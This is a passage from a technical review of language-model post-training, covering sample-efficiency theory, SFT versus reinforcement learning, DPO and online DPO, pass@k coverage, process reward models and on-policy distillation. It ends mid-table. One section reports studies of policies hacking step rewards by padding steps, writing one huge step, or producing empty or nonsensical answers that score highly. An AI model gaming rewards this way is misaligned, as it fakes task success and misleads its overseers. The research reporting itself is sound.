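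Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, samples many answers but initially requests rewards only for those sufficiently different from the ones it has already checked. The number of rewards it requires grows polynomially with the number of adjustable parameters and doesn't depend on coverage. Poor coverage therefore increases the computation needed, but not necessarily the number of human labels.

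These results apply to policies in which training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features, and they assume that such a policy can represent the optimum. They also assume that an algorithm can learn about an answer only by sampling it. A demonstration breaks this assumption by providing a good answer that the policy would rarely or never write.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu reach a similar conclusion for policy gradients. Their simplified model also trains only a final layer, and each prompt has exactly one correct sequence. If the starting model writes that sequence with probability $\alpha$, the number of reward checks needed to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ is, apart from logarithmic factors,

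$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\Big(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\varepsilon\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ measures how clearly the features separate correct tokens from wrong ones. The formula is manageable when $\alpha$ is one in a hundred. When the starting model does no better than random guessing, $1/\alpha$ grows exponentially with the length of the answer. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, they found that the post-trained Qwen3-8B was more likely than its base model to solve many of the problems. On some problems, however, the estimated chance of success was zero for both models.

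Pretraining supplies much of the coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that next-token prediction implicitly improves coverage, and that coverage improves faster than the prediction loss on new text. That loss can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will respond to reinforcement learning.

### One reward or a reward for every step

It seems obvious that a reward for each step should make learning much easier than one reward at the end. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that this is not always true if "easier" refers to the amount of data. They consider a fixed dataset of $n$ episodes of $H$ steps, each labelled only with the total of its step rewards. An algorithm can fit step rewards that add up to the observed totals and then train on those. For any policy, the error in its estimated total reward is at most on the order of

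$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $\mathcal R$ is the set of candidate reward functions and must include the true one. $C_{\text{sa}}$ compares how often the policy and the dataset take each action in each state. Outcome labels are then no worse than step labels, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

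This result is less encouraging for language models because it is most useful when many different episodes pass through the same states, so that the data can cover every state without covering every episode. In token-by-token generation, the state is the whole text so far, so once two answers differ, they never share a state again. At the last token, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the ratio of the probabilities of whole answers, which can be exponentially large.

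A later paper, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), studied agents that collect their own episodes. The number of episodes its algorithm needs is proportional to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ times measures of how varied the possible behaviour is and how complex the reward and value functions are. But the paper also constructed a two-step problem, with a reward that has $d$ parameters, where learning from outcome rewards requires exponentially many episodes in $d$, while learning from step rewards requires about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

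Ren and Xie (2026) study learning from fixed datasets in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They prove that when each of an episode's $H$ steps is worth up to 1 point and the goal is to maximise the total, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, even with good coverage. If the permitted error is a fixed share of the maximum total, the number of episodes grows in proportion to $H^2$, so doubling the episode length requires four times as many episodes, which is demanding but feasible.

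The result changes if an episode earns a reward only when every step succeeds. In that case, any algorithm may need on the order of $2^H$ episodes for $H$ steps, or about a million for 20 steps. One error can invalidate a mathematical proof, so proofs are closer to this case, and the favourable results for summed rewards may not apply to them.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also contrast their results with those of Jia and colleagues. Learning a good reward function from outcomes may take little data, but the policy still has to find answers that score well on it. Suppose the policy must produce an unknown six-digit number and starts with random guesses. Checking only complete numbers can take a million attempts, while checking after each digit takes at most 60. For $N$ tokens with $k$ choices each, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's worst-case bounds grow as $k^N$ with outcome rewards and as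 $Nk$ with rewards at every token.

### Demonstrations first, then harder tasks

The usual remedy is to start with SFT. In the toy calculation, SFT takes 4.8 units of time to raise the pass rate from 0.1% to 10%, and reinforcement learning takes another 13 to reach 50%. The total is 18 units, compared with 1,013 for reinforcement learning alone. Raising a real policy's pass rate from 0.1% to 10% would reduce the average number of attempts per success from 1,000 to 10. SFT requires demonstrations, but they only need to make the policy succeed occasionally.

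A developer without demonstrations can begin with easier tasks that use the same skills. The policy from the earlier example, which gets each step right 90% of the time, solves 35% of 10-step problems but only 0.5% of 50-step ones. If training on the short problems raises its accuracy per step to 99%, it will solve 61% of the long ones, even though it has never received a reward for a long problem.

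Huang and colleagues show that this progression can happen without a planned schedule. When training mixes problems of many lengths, the easiest ones supply the first gradients, and progress on them makes slightly longer ones learnable. The policy improves steadily if the lengths increase gradually, but if there are large gaps between them, it stops improving for a long time and then improves suddenly. They found the same pattern in multiplication experiments as the number of digits increased, and with large gaps, performance on some of the harder problems never improved. The theory assumes that the policy can already perform the individual operations and that long and short problems need the same ones, so an easier problem that calls for a different method may not help.

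Developers can also adjust the mixture of problems as the policy improves. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) treats the choice of difficulty as part of the reinforcement learning algorithm. In one stage, a scheduler adjusts the difficulty of each type of task during training. Between major stages, the developers test the current policy on their datasets and remove the problems it now finds too easy. They report that if these problems remain, errors in the checker and incomplete code tests can dominate what little signal is left, so that further training achieves nothing.

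Selecting problems near a 50% pass rate avoids wasted attempts, but measuring pass rates also takes attempts. A strict filter can also exclude the hardest problems permanently. A developer who discards every problem with no success in 16 attempts will throw out 85% of the problems that the policy solves 1% of the time, so discarded problems are worth retesting as the policy improves.

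## Supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning compared in experiments

Whether SFT outperforms reinforcement learning depends partly on who wrote the SFT training answers. A stronger model's answers can contain methods that the policy would almost never find by trial and error. If the policy wrote the answers, both methods learn from the policy's own attempts and should perform more similarly. The result also depends on which tasks are tested, because a method can raise accuracy on the training task while making the model worse at others.

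### Demonstrations from a stronger model

Many open models of 2023 were trained first on GPT-3.5's answers and then on GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers. The second stage clearly improved them, which seemed to show the value of learning from preferences. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the second stage helped because it made up for a weak teacher, GPT-3.5, in the first.

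They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a dataset whose answers come from GPT-3.5, and trained several open base models in three ways:

- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then direct preference optimisation (DPO) on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%.
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. For most base models, training on preferences raised the win rate by more than 10 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. But SFT on GPT-4's answers did at least as well for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations for the first stage, the preference stage added little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. The test favored preference training, since the same model supplied the training preferences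 and judged the final answers.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the policy's own answers were too poor to learn much from. They illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, in which the teacher usually picks answers around the 80th percentile and the student around the 40th. Imitating the teacher produced more reward than learning from 500,000 comparisons of the student's answers, because hardly any of the compared answers were as good as the teacher's. Another of their experiments suggests that poor answers are only part of the explanation. Llama 7B, the one model that gained little from GPT-4's preferences, scored 45.0% after training on comparisons that included its own answers and only 47.6% when Mistral 7B's answers replaced them. Mistral did well with either set (71.1% and 68.5%), so the base model mattered more than the source of the answers.

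The case for SFT here assumes that good demonstrations exist and cost less than finding successes by trial and error. If one attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a success costs $c/p$ on average. At one cent per attempt, that is 2 cents when the pass rate is 50% and \$10 when it is 0.1%. An expert who charges \$100 for a solution is cheaper only when the pass rate is below 0.01%. GPT-4's answers were cheap, and Sharma and colleagues point out that a language model may even use more computation to compare two answers than to write one. People usually find comparing easier than writing, so the researchers warn against applying their result to human feedback. Demonstrations from a stronger model are also unavailable to anyone training the strongest model in a field.

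Later work on reasoning also favors demonstrations when a much better teacher is available. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared two descendants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and the other trained by reinforcement learning. They measured pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning consistently beat the original, whether it had one attempt or many. However, the comparison did not equalise the resources used, and the demonstrations depended on an earlier search, because DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

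A few demonstrations may be enough if reinforcement learning follows. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they chose 20 problems that the policy rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, ran SFT on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran GRPO on a wider set. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The method also adjusts the difficulty of the problems in each round, so the gain may not come entirely from the teacher's solutions.

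### The policy's own successes

Rejection sampling keeps the policy's correct answers and runs supervised finetuning (SFT) on them. Expert iteration repeats this with the updated policy. For one prompt and one small update, SFT on correct answers sampled from the current policy moves it in the same direction as the policy gradient. Any difference in results must come from longer training, the weight given to each prompt, or the use of failed answers.

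*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* compares the two methods on an artificial task in which a transformer rewrites strings of symbols. The model first learned chains of basic rewrites, and then received a reward only for correct final answers. Supervised finetuning on the model's own successes helped early on and then levelled off. Reinforcement learning solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. This supports the view that training only on successes eventually does worse than reinforcement learning, although one artificial task is weak evidence for language models in general.

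Stale samples could cause such a plateau. Jiang and colleagues describe work showing that SFT on filtered answers maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound follows from the inequality $u\ge 1+\log u$. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ wrote the answers and $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[r]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[r\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

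The last term is the SFT objective on the old policy's successes, apart from a constant. The two sides are equal when the policy has not changed, and the bound loosens as the policy changes. If the new policy is twice as likely to write a successful answer, that answer's true contribution doubles, but its contribution to the bound is only 1.69 times as large. If the new policy is ten times as likely to write it, the contribution to the bound is only 3.3 times as large. Importance weights or new answers from the updated policy can tighten the bound.

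Sampling new answers after each round of training can also solve problems the model failed before. If training on other problems raises a hard problem's pass rate from 0.1% to 5%, the next 16 attempts will probably include a correct answer. Expert iteration can then train on that answer, while a single round of rejection sampling ends before those attempts are made.

The weight on each prompt depends on how many successes the filter keeps. Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts at each of two problems, one that it solves half the time and one that it solves 5% of the time. If the filter keeps every success, the easier problem contributes ten times as many answers on average, which is also the ratio under the plain policy gradient. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cuts the ratio to about 4.4 in large groups. A filter that keeps at most one success per problem cuts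 it to 1.8. Rejection sampling can therefore give hard problems more weight than GRPO does, so weighting alone is unlikely to explain a general disadvantage.

Training on failed answers offers a better explanation. Suppose the policy answers 17 × 24 with 398 in 60% of attempts and 418 in 30%, and reaches the correct answer, 408, by one method in 6% and by another in 4%. If training lowers the score of 398 until its probability is 30%, every other answer becomes 1.75 times as likely, including the wrong answer 418. The pass rate rises from 10% to 17.5%, and the two correct methods keep their relative shares. Rewarding a success by the more common method would instead make the rarer one less likely.

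Several experiments suggest that the relative weight given to successes and failures in training matters. Jiang and colleagues cite one in which penalising wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, often matched or beat standard reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 maths problems, with eight attempts at each. The original model solved 78.5% of the hard OlympiadBench problems within 256 attempts. This fell to 68.7% after training that weighted successes and failures equally, but only to 74.6% when successes were given less weight.

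They also trained a version only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, with a reward of −1 for each failure. Rejection sampling and GRPO get no training signal from such groups. Yet this version solved more problems within 256 attempts than the original model did on two difficult benchmarks. Making one wrong answer among thousands less likely should barely help on that problem, so the benefit probably comes from changes that carry over to other answers and problems. To isolate the effect of training on failures, researchers would still need to compare expert iteration with a policy gradient, using equally fresh samples and the same weight on each prompt.

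### Direct preference optimisation and online training

DPO trains the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model and without generating new answers. It uses the formula for the best KL-penalised policy, turned round to give the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Two answers to the same prompt share the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between their scores. Putting the trained policy in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

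$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

where people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, and the policy has become twice as likely as the reference to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the other. The difference inside the sigmoid is $0.1\times\log 4$, or 0.14, which gives the preferred answer a 53% chance of winning and a loss of 0.63. To predict a 73% chance, the policy would have to change the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 22,000.

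Training a reward model and then optimising the policy against it with reinforcement learning usually works better in practice than DPO. DPO seems the more sensible choice in theory, because neither a reward model nor the answers the policy generates can add information about people's preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that both methods reach the same policy under ideal conditions, which include perfect optimisation and a reward model that can represent exactly the same scoring functions as the policy.

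To find out why, the researchers trained Pythia models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used the DPO loss for both routes. For the online version, a reward model trained on the same human comparisons ranked 25 new answers per prompt, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. GPT-4o judged the results against human-written summaries. Each win rate is the average of three runs:

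| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| SFT, then DPO for twice as long | 52.2% | not reported |
| SFT, then online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| SFT, then DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO improved on DPO with no extra human labels and no extra updates, though it used more computation, for the reward model and the 25 answers. Large gaps between reward scores cannot explain the advantage either, because DPO uses only which answer ranked higher.

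The proposed explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Suppose readers want summaries that mention the author's question and stay under 30 words. A reward model can learn that rule from fairly few comparisons, while a policy has to learn what to write for every kind of post. In standard learning theory, the number of examples needed to choose among $M$ candidates grows roughly with $\log M$. If there were $2^{10}$ plausible reward models and $2^{1000}$ plausible policies, choosing a reward model would take about a hundredth as many labels as choosing a policy. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that scores well under the chosen reward model, which takes computation but no more labels.

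Real reward models are often as large as the policy, so this argument holds only if large networks need less data to learn simple rules than complicated rules. Some evidence supports this. When the researchers picked the best of up to 25 summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a larger one did no better. Separate reward models also predicted unseen comparisons better than the scores implied by a DPO policy did.

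If the explanation is right, online DPO should lose its advantage when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. The researchers tried two such tasks. In the first, which used two-word summaries, DPO had a win rate of 21.9% and online DPO 23.2%. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary hidden from the model. Judging then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online DPO scored 0.352, DPO 0.354 and twice as much DPO 0.358.

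Both results fit the prediction, but the two-word test can be interpreted another way. There are far fewer good two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset may already contain most of them, leaving little for new samples to add. The paper also reports evidence against five other explanations, including a benefit from the new samples themselves, but does not claim to rule them out completely.

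Online training does not always outperform offline training. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments with Mistral 7B, DPO raised the win rate by 14.4 points, compared with 3.4 for the best PPO run. They suspect that their limited computing budget held PPO back. Their DPO data also paired each of the policy's answers with one from GPT-3.5, so DPO, unlike PPO, could train the policy to imitate a better model's answers.

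### Learning new variants and forgetting old skills

Chu and colleagues (2025) argued in an influential paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, that reinforcement learning transfers better to unfamiliar tasks than supervised finetuning does. One of their tests was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Given 5, 4, 10 and 7, it might answer (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. The researchers then counted them as 11, 12 and 13 to test whether the model had learned arithmetic or only the training game.

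Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, followed accuracy on the changed game through SFT and then PPO:

| Stage | Llama, 11 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Best point, early in SFT | 17.5% | 19.7% |
| End of SFT | 9.0% | 17.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 15.4% | 19.7% |

SFT first improved accuracy on the changed game and then reduced it, while accuracy on the original game kept rising. Reinforcement learning recovered about three quarters of the accuracy Llama had lost on the changed game and nearly all of what Qwen had lost, but somewhat reduced accuracy on the original game. It did not take either model above its early SFT peak, so stopping SFT at that peak would have worked as well on the changed game without reinforcement learning. When SFT had gone on too long, reinforcement learning could no longer restore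 the lost accuracy.

How reinforcement learning compares with the end of SFT therefore depends heavily on when SFT ended. The differences are also small. If the test had 234 hands, which would fit the percentages, Qwen's score fell by six hands during SFT and then rose by six. Jin and colleagues chose the early peak by its accuracy on the changed game, which favors results that were high by chance. They describe the decline as forgetting, but a changed rule in the same game is closer to a test of transfer than of older skills.

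They also looked for a cause in the weights. A weight matrix can be split into a set of directions and the strength with which it stretches each one. Both kinds of training left the strengths almost unchanged and rotated the directions. Resetting the directions with the largest strengths, or those in the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70% to 80% of performance on the changed game. But both kinds of training rotated the directions by nearly the same angles, so the amount of rotation can't explain why SFT did harm and reinforcement learning repaired it.

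A likelier cause is the size of the updates that SFT makes on unlikely text. Jiang and colleagues explain that SFT is mathematically a kind of reinforcement learning in which matching the demonstration earns a reward of

$$\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

and any other answer earns nothing. If the policy would write a demonstration once in 100 million attempts, the implied reward is 100 million. SFT therefore pulls hardest towards the text that is least like the model's own. A policy gradient trains on answers the policy already writes, with rewards that usually stay within a narrow range. One proposed fix for SFT multiplies each token's loss by that token's probability, and Jiang and colleagues report that it improves generalisation.

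Reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting. InstructGPT got much worse at reading comprehension until OpenAI mixed pretraining text back in.

Transfer also depends on how far the new task is from the old one. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* finds that reinforcement learning significantly improves performance on unfamiliar combinations of familiar steps, whereas SFT often keeps models close to the reasoning they have seen. *OMEGA* (2025) found less transfer. It trained models on pairs of maths skills separately, and they often scored above 69% on each. The improvement almost never carried over to problems that needed both skills together, and accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. The skills combined better when they were closely related and training had reinforced both of them enough.

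### New abilities or more reliable ones

A model that solves more problems on the first attempt may have learned to solve new ones, or it may have become more consistent on those it could already solve sometimes. Yue and colleagues used large numbers of attempts to tell these apart. For a problem with pass rate $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose training raises one problem's pass rate from 30% to 90% and lowers another's from 1% to zero. The average first-attempt success rate rises from 15.5% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost always solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model solves only the first.

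Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the original model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The original model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could already produce them.

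The choice of algorithm made little difference. PPO, GRPO and four other methods all left first-attempt accuracy more than 40 points below what the original model achieved in 256 attempts. Sampling more randomly from the trained model, to make its answers as varied as the original's, did not close the gap between the two models when both were allowed many attempts.

With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of 25 such problems, the original model produced at least one valid solution for 24. The programming results are further evidence against guessing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

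*What Broke & Why* reports the same crossover in November 2026. Reinforcement learning raised the first-attempt accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 2.1 points, but the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the model's internals and concludes that training changed the distribution of final outputs but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors.

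The best objection to this reading comes from Chen and colleagues, who argue that pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. A small increase $\Delta p$ in a problem's pass rate raises pass@$k$ by about

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\Delta p$$

For $k=256$, the multiplier is about 198 at a pass rate of 0.1% and practically zero at 12.5%. Once one attempt in eight succeeds, further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still make the policy's answers less varied. Most of the effort in standard training goes into such problems. In the paper's experiments, increasing training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average first-attempt accuracy on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

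Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so the original model may already have been able to solve some of the "new" problems. These results still show that a falling average can hide gains on individual problems.

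They also designed a method that concentrates training on problems with few or no successes:

| Benchmark | Original model, 1 attempt | New method, 1 attempt | Original model, 256 attempts | New method, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 63.3% |

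Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reliability without reducing the range of problems solved. The evidence that it expands the range is weaker. Only the AIME 2025 result shows a clear gain at 256 attempts, and that gain is 10 points, or three of the competition's 30 problems. GRPO had higher first-attempt accuracy on AIME (10.8%) and MATH-500 (77.5%), so the new method's wider range comes with some loss of reliability.

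Artificial tasks give clearer evidence of new abilities, because researchers can control what the model knows beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that models learned new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones. The symbol-rewriting experiment also suggests that reinforcement learning can teach new skills, since the pretrained model did not match the trained one even when given more attempts.

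Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a limit to this in *Select and Improve*. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model an unfamiliar arithmetic in which made-up symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10 and results wrap around after 10. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations, which suits working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which suits working backwards.

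In one experiment, researchers trained models with SFT on problems of 2 to 5 steps and then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on problems of 6 to 9 steps. All the models were about 80% accurate after SFT. During reinforcement learning on the longer problems, models that had seen only forward solutions levelled off at about 60%, and those that had seen only backward solutions at about 50%. Models that had seen both reached at least 95%. At first they chose between the two methods at random, but reinforcement learning taught them which one suited each problem. They also became better at carrying out the methods. No model that had seen only one method discovered the other.

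These findings are easier to reconcile if we specify whether "ability" means completing a single step or solving a whole problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making individual steps more reliable. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time. Its pass rate is about 0.004%, and even 256 attempts have less than a 1% chance of producing a correct solution. If training on shorter problems raises accuracy per step to 95%, the pass rate rises to 36%, and at least one of 256 attempts will almost certainly succeed. The model could already do each step some of the time, but before this training it could not solve the whole problem in a practical number of attempts.

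Yue and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence of how ordinary reinforcement learning affected the models they tested, but only weak evidence of the method's limits. They suggest that better exploration, longer training or interaction with an environment might change the outcome. A user who sees one answer benefits from the gain in reliability whatever happens to coverage. Coverage matters more when a program can check hundreds of attempts and keep the one that works.

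### What the comparisons held fixed

| Comparison | Held fixed | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-4's answers or training on GPT-4's preferences (Sharma and colleagues) | Prompts, base model and judge | SFT, or equal |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning or reinforcement learning (Yue and colleagues) | Starting model | SFT |
| SFT on the policy's own successes or reinforcement learning (*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*) | Pretrained model and task | Reinforcement learning, after SFT levelled off |
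| DPO or online DPO (*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*) | Human comparisons, SFT model, loss and number of updates | Online DPO, except on two-word summaries and ROUGE-L |
| SFT alone or followed by reinforcement learning, on a changed card game (Jin and colleagues) | Base model and training game | Reinforcement learning beat the end of SFT but not its early peak |
| Original model or the same model after reinforcement learning (Yue and colleagues) | Prompts and number of attempts | Reinforcement learning with few attempts, the original with many |
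| Reinforcement learning with or without a few teacher solutions (Cai and colleagues) | Starting models and benchmarks | With teacher solutions and adjusted difficulty |

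## Ways to give more feedback per attempt

If reinforcement learning is slow because each attempt gets a single score at the end, scoring its individual steps or tokens should speed it up. Besides a critic, developers can get this extra feedback from a judge of individual steps, a stronger model or a written solution. Each of these has worked in some experiments and failed in others.

### Rewards for each step

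A process reward model scores the steps of an answer, either as well as or instead of the final result. In "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so the answer is 398", it should give the first product a high score and the second a low one. In the earlier example of a 50-step solution, step rewards gave a signal about 175 times stronger than a single reward at the end.

The model first needs examples of good and bad steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes three sources of labels. For the PRM800K dataset, people judged whether each step was valid. The Math-Shepherd method has a language model finish the solution several times from each step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Other developers ask a language model to judge the steps.

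Suppose a model is calculating 17 × 24, and 6 of 8 continuations from "17 × 20 = 340" reach the correct answer, 408, but only 1 of 8 from "17 × 4 = 58" does. Math-Shepherd's labels then identify the second product as the mistake. But the labels measure the chance of success from each step, so a wrong step can get a good label if the model usually corrects the error later. With 8 continuations per step, labelling a 50-step solution also takes 400 extra generations. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) avoids this sampling by measuring how much each step raises the model's probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. This reduced the computation needed for labelling by more than 80%.

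*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method that combines step scores with a check of the final answer. For an answer with $M$ steps, the reward is

$$r_{\text{mix}}=\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}r_{\text{step}}(s_m)+(1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{final}}$$

where $r_{\text{final}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ here sets the weight on the steps. Suppose $\lambda=0.5$ and two answers are both wrong. One has step scores of 1, 0 and 1, and the other 0, 0 and 1. Their rewards are 0.33 and 0.17, so GRPO can learn something from a group in which every answer failed. The reward still comes at the last token, though, so the update does not single out the faulty step.

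Many RLHF answers have no steps to mark right or wrong. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* proposes dividing the reward model's score among the parts of a text with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. The rule averages how much each part adds to the score over every order of adding the parts. Suppose a condolence letter scores 2 with both a memory of the person and an offer of help, 1 with only the memory, and 0 with only the offer or with neither. The memory adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its share is 1.5, and the offer's share is 0.5. Dividing the score this way makes the reward denser but adds no information about what people prefer. The calculation also needs scores for incomplete letters, which a reward model trained on complete ones may judge badly.

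### How policies exploit step rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process rewards among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts in developing the model, for three reasons. First, general reasoning is hard to divide into well-defined steps. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned judge of steps leads to reward hacking, in which the policy finds ways to score well without solving the problem, so developers need extra computation to retrain the judge. The process reward model was good at reranking finished answers, but in large-scale reinforcement learning its benefits were small for the computation it used. DeepSeek added that these failures do not show that the approach cannot work.

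Adding up step scores can lead to reward hacking through padding, since ten mediocre steps at 0.5 total 5 and three good ones at 0.9 total only 2.7. *Stop Summation* (2025) proposes using the lowest score instead, which favors the three good steps. Reward hacking still occurred in other forms. One choice of baseline penalized answers with more steps, and the model learned to write a single, extremely long step. In another case it wrote no steps at all. The paper adds verifiable rewards to address this, but a run that also doubled the process rewards collapsed at training step 365.

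*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a judge trained on step labels with one trained without them. The policy eventually exploited both. With the first judge, it learned to write empty or nonsensical answers that scored highly. With the second, it took substantially longer to learn an exploit, which was to write one step and stop.

Training the judge on more data may help, but the judge has to stay accurate as the policy changes. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), a judge trained on 10,000 rollouts gave the policy steadily higher scores while the policy's real success rate peaked and then fell. Policies over-optimise against ordinary reward models in the same way, but here the policy has more scores per answer to exploit.

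*Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses step scores more cautiously. It uses them only to guide the search, by deciding where to run rollouts, and the outcome alone determines the reward. A high score from the judge therefore doesn't directly increase the policy's reward.

### A stronger model's verdict on every token

On-policy distillation replaces the judge of steps with a stronger language model, the teacher. It combines the main advantage of reinforcement learning, practice on the student's own answers, with feedback on every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from October 2025, describes a simple version:

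1. The student writes an answer, or only the beginning of one, and records the probability it gave each token.
2. The teacher reads the same text in a single pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each of those tokens.
3. Each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. A policy gradient update uses these advantages in place of ones based on a reward.

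In symbols, with $\pi_T$ for the teacher, this difference is the logarithm of a ratio:

$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Take three tokens from the wrong answer to 17 × 24, treating each number as one token. The last column shows the advantage from a pass/fail reward when half of the answers in the group succeed:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage from the teacher | Advantage from the final reward |
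|---|---|---|---|---|
| "340" | 0.80 | 0.99 | +0.21 | −0.5 |
| "58" | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 | −0.5 |
| "398" | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.5 |

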